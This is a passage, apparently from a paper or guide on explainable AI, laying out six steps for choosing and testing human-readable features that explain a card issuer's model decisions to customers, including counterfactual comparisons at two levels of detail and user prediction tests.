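1. Fix the aim and the audience. The customer needs features that she can check against her own statements and perhaps change. Ramon and colleagues' experiments support this step for preference, since the favoured level of detail varied with the decision. For understanding, the support comes mainly from experience in projects like those of Zytek and colleagues.

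2. List everything the model reads, including transformed and estimated values. The issuer's list might contain thousands of shops and a purchasing score from another company. This step rests on judgement and project experience, but the issuer can't check what its features leave out unless it has the full list.

3. Propose features at more than one level, such as "entertainment" and "night clubs", and record how to calculate each from the inputs. Experts and customers can suggest names and groupings. The alcohol experiment gives some support for features with few values, although its choice of cases may account for part of the result.

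4. Run the checks on the model. The issuer should see whether encoding and decoding alone changes the output, how well the features predict the output, and how much the output varies within each combined feature. Published experiments and worked examples show that each check can reveal a real problem. How much error to accept is a matter of judgement.

5. Compare counterfactuals at two levels of detail. If spending less on entertainment changes the decision only when the customer goes to fewer night clubs, the explanation should name night clubs. If nearly any cut in entertainment has the same effect, the broader feature is shorter and loses little. The experiments with blood cells and scanned documents show that the division into features can change an explanation. The rule for choosing between the two levels rests on judgement.

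6. Test the features with the audience. Some customers would see explanations at one level, some at the other, and some only the decisions. All of them would then predict the model's decisions for new customers without help, and say separately which explanation they prefer. Warren and colleagues' alcohol experiment and the OCTET driving study used similar prediction tests. The new cases should be a varied sample, so that nobody can answer them all with one simple rule.

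If customers prefer one level but make better predictions with the other, the issuer has to decide which result matters more. When the aim is advice or a chance to dispute the decision, understanding should outweigh preference, because a customer who likes an explanation but misreads it may change the wrong purchases. The order of the steps is also a matter of judgement, but there is a good reason to check the model before testing people. Otherwise, customers might understand a feature well even though it misdescribes how the model works.
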